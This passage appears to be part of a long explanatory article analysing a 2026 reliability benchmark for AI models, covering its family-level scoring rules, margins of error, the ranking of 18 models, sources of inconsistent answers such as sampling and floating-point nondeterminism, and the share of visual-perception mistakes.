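Kelly and colleagues also compute a ceiling, family pass@4, and subtract this floor, family pass^4, from it to get the Family Reliability Gap. In the example with one mistake, the model solved every sign at least once in any four tries, so the ceiling is 100% and the gap is 67 points.

The ceiling is harder to pin down than the floor. Faisal describes it as solving a family "at least once", and Rojas as getting a question right once across repeated tries. These descriptions fit several rules, which can give very different results. Take a model that always reads three of the neon signs correctly and always gets the fourth wrong:

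| Possible rule for family pass@4 | Ceiling for this family | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the 16 answers is right | 100% | 100 points |
| Average of the four prompts' pass@4 | 75% | 75 points |
| Every prompt is right at least once in four tries | 0% | 0 points |
| At least one of four rounds is right on all four prompts | 0% | 0 points |

The published scores make the rule about whole rounds very unlikely. If every family were equally hard for the model that scored 18.6%, it would get a round right 65.7% of the time (0.657 to the fourth power is 0.186) and at least one round in four right 98.6% of the time. If some families were harder than others, its ceiling would be lower for the same floor. For instance, if the model got a round right 75% of the time on half the families and 49% on the other half, its floor would be about the same but its ceiling would be only 96%. Families surely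 differ at least that much, yet Kelly and colleagues report ceilings of 98.5% or higher for a group of 12 models that includes this one.

The scores don't show which of the other rules applies. Most likely, the model must answer every prompt correctly at least once, because this mirrors the rule for the floor. The gap would then measure only inconsistency, in families where the model can answer every prompt but doesn't always do so. If one right answer out of 16 were enough, the gap would also include variants that the model can never answer, and the top five models' perfect ceilings would be much less impressive.

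Under any of these rules, the gap is useful only alongside the floor, because a model that got every answer wrong would have a gap of zero. The gap also adds little to a ranking that already lists the floor. The 12 models' ceilings all lie between 98.5% and 100%, so each model's gap is within 1.5 points of 100% minus its floor.

### Test conditions and grading

The models answered each question in a single reply, without web search or code. According to Faisal, they also had no system prompt (standing instructions a developer places before the user's message).

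These conditions make the models easier to compare but differ from how most people use them. A chatbot app usually has a long system prompt and may let the model run code to enlarge part of a picture, which could help it identify the third letter of a word on a neon sign. Rojas notes that each model ran at particular settings, and that scores change with the amount of computation a model uses to reason about an answer.

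Grading even short text answers takes some judgment. The neon sign question requires semicolons between the colors, so a strict grader would reject the right colors separated by commas. Faisal and Rojas don't say whether a program, a person or another language model compares the answers with the key.

The choice of grader matters because a grader's mistakes affect the score as much as a model's do. If a grader wrongly rejected one correct answer in 200 at random, a perfect model would score about 92%, roughly what the best model got. A simple program that compares short answers is unlikely to make random mistakes, but a language model might.

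### Why the margins of error use whole families

A different set of 136 families, or another six attempts at each prompt, would have produced somewhat different scores. To show how much the scores could vary, Google used the bootstrap method with 10,000 resamples, Rojas reports. For each resample, a computer draws 136 families at random from the exam's 136, with repeats allowed, so some appear two or three times and others not at all. It then calculates the model's score on them. The range that holds the middle 95% of the 10,000 scores is the usual 95% confidence interval.

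The computer draws families rather than single prompts because the four prompts in a family are similar. A model that misjudges the colors on one neon sign will probably have trouble with the other three, so four prompts from one family provide less information than four unrelated prompts. Drawing prompts separately would ignore this and make the intervals too narrow. In the extreme case where a model always does equally well on all four, the 544 prompts provide only as much information as 136 unrelated ones, and the correct interval for single-attempt accuracy is twice as wide as the one from drawing prompts separately. For family pass^4, the computer has to draw whole families anyway, because single prompts have no score.

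The intervals don't account for wrong answer keys or the effects of choosing questions that models had already missed, because every resample comes from the same families. Overlapping intervals also don't prove that two models are equally good, since both answered the same questions and may have found the same families hard. A better comparison would calculate the difference between the two models' scores in each resample.

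### Where pass^k comes from

Pass@k was already common in tests of code writing, where automatic checks can pick out an attempt that works. In June 2024, Yao and colleagues at Sierra, which makes AI agents for customer service, introduced pass^k for this kind of work, where an agent has to be reliable every time.

The benchmark τ-bench has 115 tasks set in an online shop and 50 at an airline. In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. A language model plays the customer, and the agent has to follow the shop's rules while it looks up and changes records in a database. The agent succeeds if the database ends up exactly as it should and the agent has given the customer the necessary information. GPT-4o, the best model tested, succeeded in over 60% of single attempts at the shop tasks, but its pass^8, the chance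 of succeeding in all eight attempts at a task, was below 25%.

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to technical support, where the simulated customer also has to act, for example by turning off airplane mode on a phone. The paper describes pass^k as "the fraction of k independent runs that succeed", which differs from the original requirement that all k runs succeed. Three successes in four runs would give 75% under that description but would not meet the original requirement.

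Barres and colleagues also found that the simulated customers in the τ-bench shop made errors in 40% of conversations, and critical errors in 12%. Tighter controls reduced these rates to 16% and 6% in the new support tasks. If a run fails because the simulated customer gave the wrong information, pass^k still counts it against the agent. HFE avoids this problem by sending a fixed question, but it doesn't test conversations.

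### Is the combination new?

Kelly and colleagues claim only to be the first to test repeated runs and close variants together on elementary tasks with text and images. A claim covering every kind of task would be doubtful.

Even the original τ-bench combined consistency and robustness to some extent. Yao and colleagues ran the agent at temperature zero, a setting that makes a model nearly always choose the most probable next piece of text, and let the simulated customer vary its wording. Much of the difference between runs therefore came from the customer, and pass^k partly measured whether the agent could handle the same request in different words. *CAST* (2026) used pass^k on τ-trait, an extension of τ-bench with 218 tasks that also varies the customer's personality. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation*, a public ranking of AI agents, covers both consistency and robustness,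 and reports a substantial gap between pass@k and pass^k for every model.

All of these test agents on longer tasks, such as changing a flight under an airline's rules. None is a set of elementary questions with pictures, so they don't contradict the claim as worded. HFE also controls variation better. It repeats each prompt exactly and puts any changes in separate, fixed variants, so testers can tell whether a model answers the same question inconsistently or can't handle a particular variant.

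The main score obscures that distinction, however. A model with 6, 6, 6 and 0 right answers out of 6 has one blind spot and scores 0% on the family, while a model with 5, 5, 5 and 5 is erratic everywhere and scores about 1%. Their average pass^4 on the individual prompts is much more informative, at 75% for the model with the blind spot and 33% for the erratic one. Kelly and colleagues include this prompt-level measure in their definition of the floor, and it deserves more attention than it is likely to get beside the main score.

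### Why 16 answers?

The number 16 comes from multiplying four prompts per family by four attempts at each prompt, and neither choice has a special justification. *SEATauBench* (2026), a version of the τ-bench tests in Southeast Asian languages, instead uses k = 3 and divides pass^3 by pass@1 rather than subtracting. *T1-Bench* (2026), another test of agents, reports both pass@k and pass^k, and calculates pass^k with the same formula as Yao and colleagues.

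A different k would change the scores a lot. In the neon sign family with a single mistake, the score falls steadily from 83% at k = 1 to 67%, 50%, 33%, 17% and finally 0% at k = 6. It can also change which model comes first. Suppose an erratic model gets every prompt right 99% of the time, while a consistent model is perfect on 85% of families and always misses at least one prompt in each of the rest:

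| k | Right answers needed per family | Erratic model | Consistent model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 96% | 85% |
| 2 | 8 | 92% | 85% |
| 4 | 16 | 85% | 85% |
| 6 | 24 | 79% | 85% |
| 10 | 40 | 67% | 85% |

The erratic model scores higher when k is below four, and the consistent model does when k is above four. Both rankings are valid because the better model depends on how it will be used. The erratic model is the better choice for someone with one question to ask. Someone who wants to run the same few checks every day for a year should prefer the consistent model, provided they can find out which checks it gets wrong.

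Setting k = 4 is a reasonable compromise for an exam with six attempts per prompt. With k = 1 the exam would hardly test repetition, and with k = 6 a single wrong answer would reduce a whole family's score to zero. But four correct answers is a weaker standard than "every time." Even a model that gets a prompt wrong 5% of the time has a 74% chance of answering it correctly on all six attempts and earning full marks on it.

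Google could make the choice of k matter less by publishing family pass^k for every k from 1 to 6. Yao and colleagues drew such a curve for τ-bench, and Google could draw one for HFE from its existing attempts. A nearly flat curve would suggest that a model fails the same questions every time, while a curve that keeps falling would suggest that it makes errors at random. Larger values of k would require more attempts per prompt, with at least ten needed for k = 10.

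## How did the 18 models score?

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with 92.4% on family pass^4, the exam's main score. The weakest model got 18.6%. The table combines scores from Kelly and colleagues, Faisal and Rojas. It shows a range or a limit where the other published figures narrow the score down but don't give an exact value.

| Place | Model | Pass@1 | Family pass@4 | Family pass^4 | Gap (points) |
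|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% | 7.6 |
| 2 | GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 97.3% | 100% | 85–92% | 8–15 |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 96.8% | 100% | 82–88% | 12–18 |
| 4 | Fourth-placed model | 96–97% | 100% | 80–85% | 15–20 |
| 5 | Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 96–97% | 100% | 80.5% | 19.5 |
| 6 or lower | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | Below 97% | 98.5–100% | 73.7% | 25–26 |
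| 18 | Weakest model | At most 91% | About 98.6% | 18.6% | About 80 |

The other 11 models all scored between 18.6% and 80.5% on family pass^4.

The ranges for second, third and fourth place follow from the leaders' average. Five scores that average 85.8% add up to 429. Astra and Carbon account for 172.9 of that, which leaves 256.1 for the three models between them, or about 85.4 each. Sol came second, so it scored at least that much and no more than Astra. Neon's score would be highest, at about 88%, if Sol had the same score and the fourth model only matched Carbon. It would be lowest, at about 82%, if Sol matched Astra and the fourth model matched Neon. (Rojas gave the average as 85.6% in his article on the launch, but the technical report has 85.8%.)

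The leaders, Astra and Carbon, are only about two points apart on single attempts (pass@1) but 12 points apart on family pass^4. Even the weakest model may do respectably on a single try. Depending on how its mistakes were distributed, it could have got up to about 91% of its answers right and still passed as few families as it did. Human raters scored about the same on the seed questions.

### Does a stronger model make fewer slips?

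Kelly and colleagues' main chart shows four models each from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Scores on the chart range from 18.6% to 92.4%, and one of these three companies made the weakest model. Each company also has at least one model that scored 73.7% or more, so the company with the weakest model has another that scored at least 55 points higher. The three companies' best models are at most 19 points apart. Which of a company's models someone chooses can therefore matter far more than which company they choose.

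The weakest model is presumably a fast-tier one, but a cheaper model isn't always much less consistent. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes Astra as the company's frontier model for the hardest projects and Sol as an efficient model for everyday work. Sol costs a quarter as much as Astra for the same amount of text, but it scored only half a point lower on single attempts and beat both Carbon and Fable on the main score.

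Those two models do better in more general rankings. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), the independent testing company Artificial Analysis ranks models on an index it compiles from many benchmarks. Fable came first and Astra second, and Carbon scored 60 points to Sol's 57. On HFE, Sol beat Carbon, and Fable came sixth at best. Fable trails Astra there by almost 19 points, which is too large a gap to attribute to luck.

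A likely reason is that HFE depends heavily on vision. More than half of its families include a picture, and a model can excel at physics problems and still be poor at judging where things are. Artificial Analysis also has an early version of a robotics test, which measures how well language models understand and plan actions in the real world. Astra scored 79 on it, Sol 78 and Fable 75, the same order as on HFE, but the differences are small, so this is only weak support. Google could check the explanation by publishing separate scores for the text families and the ones with images. If Fable nearly matched Astra on text, its problem would be with pictures rather than with consistency in general.

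Neon's third place is also a little surprising, because Faisal calls Carbon, which came fifth, Google's flagship. A flagship is usually the model a company considers best at difficult work, and it isn't necessarily the best at easy tasks like counting mugs. Neon led Carbon by between one and eight points, or about two to ten families, which is small enough that Carbon might well come out ahead on a different set of questions.

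### How firm is the order?

At 0.74 points per family, Astra finished about ten families short of a perfect score and about 16 ahead of Carbon.

Kelly and colleagues include 95% confidence intervals in their chart. A textbook formula gives a limit on how wide such intervals should be. For a score *s* on 136 families, the margin on either side is

1.96 × √(*s*(1 − *s*) / 136).

The formula gives Astra a margin of 4.5 points, or a range of roughly 88% to 97%. The margin is 6.7 points for Carbon and 7.4 for Fable. The formula treats every family as a complete pass or a complete failure, which produces the most variation possible. HFE gives partial credit, so the real margins should be somewhat smaller.

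To compare two models, one can combine their margins in the same way:

| Comparison | Lead (points) | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Astra over Carbon | 11.9 | 8.0 |
| Astra over Fable | 18.7 | 8.6 |
| Carbon over Fable | 6.8 | 10.0 |
| Fable over the weakest model | 55.1 | 9.9 |

Astra is clearly ahead of Carbon and Fable, and Fable is clearly ahead of the weakest model. Carbon's lead over Fable is smaller than the margin, so it is too small to confirm with this calculation. Any lead Astra has over Sol is also too small, because the leaders' average limits it to about 7.2 points, and the margin for a lead that size would be 7.4. Neon and Carbon are too close to separate this way, too.

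These calculations are cautious because they ignore that all the models answered the same questions. Suppose, for simplicity, that Carbon failed 27 families outright and Fable failed 36. If Fable failed the same 27 as Carbon and nine more, Carbon did at least as well on every family, and the margin of error on its 6.6-point lead would be only 4.2 points. But if they shared only 12 failures, Fable failed 24 families that Carbon passed, and Carbon failed 15 that Fable passed. The margin of error would then be 8.9 points, and the lead could easily be luck. Google has the results for each family, so it could work out which case is closer to the truth for every pair of models.

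Finishing first out of 18 also usually takes a bit of luck. If Google wrote another 136 families in the same way, Astra's score would be more likely to fall than rise, though Astra might well stay first.

Scale Labs' leaderboard for Humanity's Last Exam groups models by statistical significance instead of ranking them on raw scores. Scale Labs warns that small score differences don't separate models whose confidence intervals overlap. If HFE's leaderboard grouped models this way instead of numbering them from 1 to 18, Astra and Sol would probably share first place, and Carbon and Fable might be in the same group too.

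These margins don't cover the choice of settings. Users can often choose how much reasoning a model does before it answers, and Rojas doesn't list the settings Google used. The choice matters most for close pairs such as Astra and Sol, where a gain of a few families might reverse the order. It could also partly explain why Fable ranks first on the Intelligence Index but lower on HFE. Artificial Analysis compared Carbon and another Claude model at their top effort settings, and HFE may not have used the equivalent for every model.

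ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, is an extreme example of how much settings can affect scores. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) that the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software, which lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) reports that the same model scored 99.9% with a different set-up, and that OpenAI's announcement highlighted the higher figure. Differences on HFE should be much smaller, because the model sends back a single reply and has no notes to carry forward. But Google DeepMind, which is one of the competitors, still has some choices to make when it runs HFE.

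### A rival's model won Google's test

According to the headline of Rojas's article of 4 December 2026, no model from the exam's own maker topped the list, which is correct. Rojas also writes that Google lost its lead, which is misleading because these were the exam's first published results. Faisal found the live leaderboard in the same order on 28 November as at launch, and Rojas names the same top three in December.

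Some of the coverage gives the wrong idea of the test. Rojas opens with a chatbot that is asked a simple arithmetic question a hundred times in a row. Models answered each HFE question six times, and only three of the 136 families test general arithmetic. Rojas also lists arithmetic, reading comprehension and logic puzzles as examples of the exam's content, but leaves out the pictures.

A hundred repetitions would be a far harder test than six. A model that misses a question 1% of the time has a 94% chance of answering it correctly six times in a row, but only a 37% chance of doing so a hundred times in a row. A reader who thinks Astra scored 92.4% on the harder test will believe it is much more reliable than HFE has shown. Faisal makes a smaller error that understates Astra's reliability when he writes that it fails nearly one family in twelve. Its failure rate of 7.6% is closer to one in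 thirteen.

The result bears on the worry that Google is ranking its own competitors. Google wrote the questions and ran the models, and it is the only company that has both the hidden prompts and their answers. It could have favored Gemini by choosing questions that suit it, training it on the hidden prompts, or giving it more generous reasoning settings. There is no evidence that Google did any of this. Bias could also be unintentional. For example, if the question writers used Gemini every day and knew its weaknesses better than those of other models, their questions would lower Google's scores.

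Google lost to OpenAI, which is good evidence that it didn't rig the exam to win. The loss is weaker evidence that the exam has no bias at all, because a small advantage could have lifted Neon from fifth place to third without anyone noticing. Bias is a greater concern for Carbon's lead over Fable than for OpenAI's lead over Google, because Carbon's lead serves Google's interest and is one of those that the simple margins can't confirm. That result alone is not a good reason to choose Google's model over Anthropic's.

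Google also decided whether to publish the results. A company whose own models finish at the bottom of its benchmark can quietly drop the benchmark or keep it for internal use. Google's models placed third and fifth out of 18, which is hardly embarrassing, and a competitor's win makes the test look more credible. Publishing these results is therefore weaker evidence of Google's impartiality than it would be if Gemini had done badly.

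Google DeepMind has itself argued for keeping test questions away from the companies whose models take the test. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write that people can trust the results only "to an extent" if a model has already seen the questions. Their August pilot tested a small Gemini model inside a sealed computing environment. The outside evaluators could not see the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and Google could not see the evaluators' prompts. The partners included the Singapore AI Safety Institute and MLCommons, an industry group that develops benchmarks.

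HFE's own arrangement falls short of that standard, at least for Gemini. The sealed environment would not fix this for the existing questions, because Google wrote them and knows the answers. It could help keep the questions hidden from other developers. Isaac and colleagues explain that in an outside test, either the evaluator must normally hand over the prompts or the developer must hand over the model. OpenAI probably did not give Google its model, so Google presumably sent the hidden prompts to OpenAI's servers and had to rely on OpenAI not to keep them.

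Outsiders can check part of Google's work by running the 112 public prompts. If they used the same settings and got very different scores, something would be wrong with how Google ran or graded the models. The public prompts are less useful for checking the ranking, because they are equivalent to only 28 families, and with so few the margin of error around a score like Astra's would be almost ten points. They also can't reveal a bias in the questions, because Google wrote the public prompts too.

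A better check would be for an independent group to write new families under the same rules, with a panel that represents each company equally, and test the models without showing Google the questions. If Carbon still beat Fable, Google's role in the original exam would no longer be a good reason to doubt that result.

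## Why does a model miss a question it can answer?

If a model counts the coffee mugs in a picture correctly five times and wrongly the sixth, the mistake must come from chance differences in how it produced its answer, because the question was the same each time. If it always counts the mugs in one picture correctly but often miscounts them in a similar picture, something about the second picture or the wording of the question makes the task harder. Both kinds of mistake lower a family's score, and they often occur together. A variant can make the model likely, rather than certain, to answer correctly, and which attempts fail is then a matter of chance.

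### How one word can spoil an answer

Chance enters when the software picks the next token (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark). As *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains, the model scores every token in its vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, based on the question and everything it has written so far. The software then converts these scores into probabilities. A token with score *z* usually gets a probability proportional to e^(*z*/*T*), where *T* is the temperature. A low temperature favors the tokens with the highest scores.

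Suppose a model is working through the picture of the mugs and has written "The blue mug is in the". The only plausible next tokens are "front", with a score of 3, and "back", with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, the software picks "front" 88% of the time. At 0.5 it picks "front" 98% of the time, and at zero it always does.

If the blue mug is in front but the software picks "back", the model has to continue from its own false statement. The most probable next step is then to leave that mug out, which gives a count of 3 instead of 4. The model may still correct the error, but reasoning can run to hundreds or thousands of tokens, so small risks add up. If a model writes 200 tokens and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being a bad pick that it never corrects, about 18% of its answers will be wrong.

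Hydari and Iqbal focus mainly on AI agents, whose behavior can vary between runs for many other reasons. A web page may change, a database may respond too slowly, or the agent may retrieve different notes. HFE avoids these problems by using a single reply without tools, which leaves only the random picks and small differences in the computation.

### Why answers vary even at temperature zero

With no random picks at temperature zero, the same question should always get the same answer. In practice it often doesn't.

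The underlying reason is that computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the total. For example, a computer may calculate (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, because the 0.1 is rounded away when it is added to such a large number, but calculate 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. A language model adds a great many numbers for each token, and adding them in a different order can slightly change the scores.

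In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), the AI company Thinking Machines multiplied the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times on a graphics chip and got exactly the same result each time. This showed that many engineers had been mostly wrong to assume that the order varied because a chip does thousands of calculations at once and they finish unpredictably.

The main cause is that a server handles several requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. The software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes, so a model's answer can depend on how many other people are using it at that moment. This happens on other kinds of chips too, according to the work quoted by Willison (2025) in *11th September 2025*.

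Thinking Machines gave an open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, and got 80 different answers. The answers were all the same for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York", and eight gave it as "New York City". Both are true, but a difference like this in the middle of a count could lead to a wrong answer. All 1,000 answers were identical when the software always added numbers in the same order. The modified software was slower, taking 42 seconds in a separate test to do what the standard software did in 26.

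Later work has filled in some of the details:

- Rounding differences change the chosen token when the two highest scores are nearly tied, according to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026).
- *LLM-42* (2026) describes how the differences build up as they pass through a model's layers and from one token to the next.
- *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) examines a cause that remains even when a server handles one request at a time. To save work, servers often reuse stored calculations from an earlier request that began the same way, and this too can change the rounding. The paper also cites a study in which benchmark scores moved by up to 16.6 points when only the software running the model changed.
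- The number and type of chips can affect the accuracy of reasoning models at temperature zero, according to research cited in *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026).

*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) points out that rounding can also matter at higher temperatures, because it shifts the probabilities from which the software draws tokens. The effect on any one draw should usually be tiny. For example, rounding might change the chance of drawing "back" from 12% to 12.01%. At these temperatures, the random draws themselves probably cause much more inconsistency than rounding does.

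Removing every source of chance would make a model's answers repeatable but not necessarily right. It could also raise the model's HFE score without making its answers more accurate. Suppose a model gets each of a family's four prompts right 90% of the time and attempts each prompt four times. If the attempts are independent, it gets all 16 answers right only 19% of the time (0.9 to the 16th power). If all its attempts at a prompt are exact copies of one another, it needs only four successes, and its chance rises to 66% (0.9 to the fourth power), even though its average accuracy is still 90%.

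This is another reason for HFE to include variants. Someone who only repeated a single prompt could mistake a model that always gives the same lucky answer for a reliable one.

### What happens when the question changes

Researchers were testing models on variants of familiar questions well before HFE. Kelly and colleagues cite *GSM-Symbolic*, a 2024 paper by Mirzadeh and colleagues, who turned grade-school math problems into templates and filled in new names and numbers. The models of the time did worse when only the numbers changed. Adding a clause that seemed relevant but didn't affect the answer lowered accuracy by up to 65%.

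In a more recent experiment, *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) changed only the wording of questions. It took about 100 questions from MMLU, a well-known multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, across six subjects including law, biology and mathematics. GPT-4o wrote a plain paraphrase of each question and a second version that replaced important names with descriptions. For example, "George Washington" might become "the first US president". Six models then answered the original and both rewrites at temperature zero.

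Average accuracy was 61.5% on the original questions, 56.4% on the paraphrases and 54.5% on the versions with descriptions, an overall drop of 7.0 points. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-235B each lost 14.6 points, while GPT-4o appeared to lose nothing.

But the figures contain an error, and the true drop was probably larger. When Reddy M and Karmakar break the results down by subject, the average on the original questions is 66.0%, not 61.5%, which makes the drop 11.5 points. The mistake seems to be in the original-question scores for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, 58.8% and 52.9%, which are the only model scores that don't match a whole number of right answers out of 96. If the breakdown by subject is correct, the two models together got about 69% of the original questions right and lost about 15 points on the versions with descriptions. The error would then explain why GPT-4o appeared to be unaffected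 by the descriptions.

There are other reasons to be careful with this experiment. DeepSeek-R1 scored only 29% on the original questions, barely better than guessing among four options, which suggests that something went wrong in running or grading it. GPT-4o may also have changed the meaning of some questions or made them harder. For example, having to work out who "the first US president" was adds a small step. All six models are also much weaker than today's best.

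Reddy M and Karmakar attribute the drop mainly to memorization. MMLU has been online for years, and a model that learned an answer along with the exact wording of its question may get it wrong when the question is reworded. Such memorization can't explain the mistakes on HFE, because Kelly and colleagues wrote new questions, but greater familiarity with some types of question could. A model has probably been trained on far more questions about the first letter of a word than about the third, so it may be more likely to get the neon sign question wrong.

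HFE's variants change the picture as well as the wording. A new picture may have overlapping mugs or a color that is harder to make out, so a model can fail a variant even if the phrasing doesn't affect it. A test could separate the two effects by rewording the question with the same picture, then changing the picture with the same wording.

### Are the mistakes scattered or clustered?

HFE's published scores reveal a good deal about how the mistakes are distributed. GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.8% of single attempts right. If every answer had the same 2.2% chance of being wrong, Astra would get all 16 answers right on 0.978^16, or about 70%, of families. If its mistakes instead filled as few families as possible, they would take up only three, and it would pass about 98%. The same calculations for the next two models give:

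| Model | Single attempts right | Families passed if mistakes were scattered | Actual score | Families passed if mistakes were packed together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 70% | 92.4% | 98% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 65% | 85–92% | 97% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 59% | 82–88% | 97% |

All three did far better than they would have with scattered mistakes, so their mistakes must cluster in particular families.

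Astra's mistakes affected roughly 11 to 14 families, assuming that Google multiplies the four prompts' scores to get a family's score. Astra gave about 72 wrong answers in 3,264 attempts, which lowered its score by the equivalent of 10.3 families. No family can lose more than its full score, so at least 11 were affected. A single mistake takes away two thirds of a family's score, so if 15 families were affected, at least 14 of them must have had just one mistake each to keep the total loss to 10.3. That would leave 58 mistakes for the last family, which has only 24 attempts.

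Astra made all 72 of its mistakes in 11 to 14 families, and answered every prompt in the other 122 or more correctly all six times. If the mistakes had been scattered at random, they would have affected about 56 families.

Chance still plays a part. A model can be as unpredictable on a particular prompt as a coin toss. The clustering means that only a few prompts are this unpredictable, and the model almost never fails on most of the others.

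It also complicates a common warning about longer tasks. Rojas writes that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy can still fail most multi-step tasks if errors compound at each step. With a 2.2% risk at every step, Astra would fail more than half of all 32-step tasks. But if the risks of real steps are as uneven as those of HFE's questions, success depends more on which steps a task includes than on how many. Astra might almost always complete a long task made up of steps it does reliably, but often fail a short one that includes a difficult count.

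### Lapses or half-learned skills?

The five best models' perfect ceilings suggest, by Kelly and colleagues' reasoning, that these models have the ability they need but use it inconsistently. But a model may instead have learned a skill only partly. Someone learning to read a clock may always get three o'clock right but sometimes read 3:55 as 4:55, because the hour hand is almost at the four. Their answers to 3:55 are inconsistent because they haven't fully learned to read clocks, rather than because of a lapse.

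A perfect ceiling doesn't rule this out, and under a loose definition it doesn't even rule out guessing. A model that has narrowed the number of mugs to three possibilities and picks one at random has an 80% chance of being right at least once in four tries. If one right answer out of 16 were enough for a whole family, the chance would be 99.8%.

The ceiling is better evidence if a model has to solve every prompt in the family, which is probably the rule. With six attempts per prompt, a model must then get at least three right on practically every prompt to score 100%. Guessing among three possibilities would achieve this on only about a third of prompts. Astra's mistakes would have to be spread over at least 24 prompts, or nearly that many, so it is very unlikely to have done so well by guessing and must be getting something right even on the questions it finds hardest.

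Astra's mistakes occur in a small group of families, usually several times in the same one. This suggests half-learned skills more than ordinary lapses, because a model that could lose track on any question would make mistakes in many more families. The weakest model must have made mistakes in at least 111 of the 136 families, even though its ceiling was nearly 99%. Lapses could explain much of that, although a weak model could also have many half-learned skills.

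The wrong answers, which Google already has, would help to tell the two apart. If a model that should answer 4 always says 5 when it is wrong, it probably misjudges the same mug each time. If its wrong answers are 2, 3, 5 and 7, it is more likely to be losing count. A pattern can also appear across questions. The older Claude model that rounded 737 buses up to 738 seemed to have made a careless slip, until researchers found that it kept making the same mistake on similar problems.

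New questions could provide stronger evidence. Researchers could start with a picture of two well-separated mugs, then add mugs one at a time or gradually move them closer together. If the skill is half-learned, the model should score perfectly on the simplest pictures and increasingly erratically past a certain point, whereas lapses should cause at least a few mistakes even on the simplest ones. Researchers could also ask the model to describe each mug before counting. If the descriptions were right but the count was wrong, the model would have seen the mugs correctly and made its mistake afterward.

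A user can catch occasional lapses by asking the same question several times and taking the most common answer. This may not work if the model has only half-learned a skill, because its most common answer may be wrong. In that case, the model probably needs better training on that skill.

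## Which questions do models get wrong, and does longer reasoning help?

The skills that most need better training are visual. According to Kelly and colleagues, 73% of the wrong answers on HFE were failures of visual perception, meaning that the model misread the picture. Rojas and Faisal give the two largest groups of these, and the other shares follow by subtraction:

| Kind of mistake | Share of wrong answers |
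|---|---|
| Misjudging position, direction or path in a picture | 31% |
| Miscounting objects | 23% |
| Other mistakes of visual perception | 19% |
| Everything else | 27% |

The 19% presumably includes misread letters and confused colors, which are easy mistakes to make on the neon sign.

Rojas and Faisal don't explain who sorted the wrong answers or how. The method matters because, as with the neon sign, a wrong answer alone may not show what caused it. *ThinkWise* (2026) sorted 200 wrong answers from each of several models into four categories: perception errors, reasoning errors, calculation errors, and answers in which the reasoning drifted away from the picture. If mistakes were divided only into visual and other, answers in the last category could go in either group.

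*Addressing Overthinking in Large Vision-Language Models via Gated Perception-Reasoning Optimization* (2026) also found a large share of visual mistakes. Perception failures were more than twice as common as reasoning errors on several benchmarks that use pictures.

The share of each type of mistake also depends on the exam's mix of questions. Mistakes about position may outnumber counting mistakes because position is harder for models, or just because more question families test it.

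### How much worse are pictures than text?

Of the 544 prompts, 316 (58%) include an image. A model that did equally badly on prompts with and without images would therefore make 58% of its mistakes on the ones with images.

Suppose that all the perception mistakes came from prompts with images and all the other mistakes came from text-only prompts. An image prompt would then produce about twice as many mistakes as a text prompt:

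(73 / 316) ÷ (27 / 228) ≈ 1.95.

The first half of that assumption is safe, because a model can't misread a picture if the prompt doesn't contain one. The second half is doubtful, because a model can see a picture correctly and still reason badly about it. Two is therefore the lowest plausible ratio of mistakes per image prompt to mistakes per text prompt, and the ratio would be 3.3 if a third of the other mistakes came from image prompts.

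The 73% also appears to pool the answers of all 18 models, which gives weak models more influence because they make more mistakes. The weakest model got at least 9% of its answers wrong, compared with 2.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra, so it contributed at least four times as many mistakes. The leaders' mistakes could be split quite differently between image and text prompts. If Astra's mistakes followed the overall pattern and the simple assumption held, it would have missed about 2.8% of its attempts at image prompts and still missed about 1.4% at text prompts.

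### What still goes wrong without a picture

Constraint satisfaction, symbolic execution and arithmetic make up 24 of the 57 text families, so many of the remaining text mistakes may come from them. However, Faisal and Rojas don't break those mistakes down by skill.

In both constraint satisfaction and symbolic execution, the right answer goes against a habit that usually helps a model. If a user asks for a description of the sea without the letter "e", the model has to avoid "the", "waves" and "blue", which would otherwise be among its most probable words. If a puzzle states that "+" means "multiply", the model has to ignore what "+" means in nearly all its training text.

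### How a model takes in a picture

Companies publish little about how their newest models process images, but open models usually work like this:

1. Software divides the picture into a grid of small squares, called patches.
2. A neural network called a vision encoder turns each patch, or small group of patches, into a list of numbers that describes what is there.
3. A further step converts these lists into the form that the language model uses for words. The results are visual tokens, and the model reads them alongside the text of the question.

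The number of visual tokens limits how much detail a model gets from an image. *See, Think, Use* (Ding, Qi and colleagues, 2026) compared a limit of 256 visual tokens with a range of 1,024 to 2,560. On a square picture 1,024 pixels wide, 256 tokens form a 16-by-16 grid, so each token summarizes a block of 64 by 64 pixels. A wisp of steam above a coffee mug might fill only a small part of one of these blocks.

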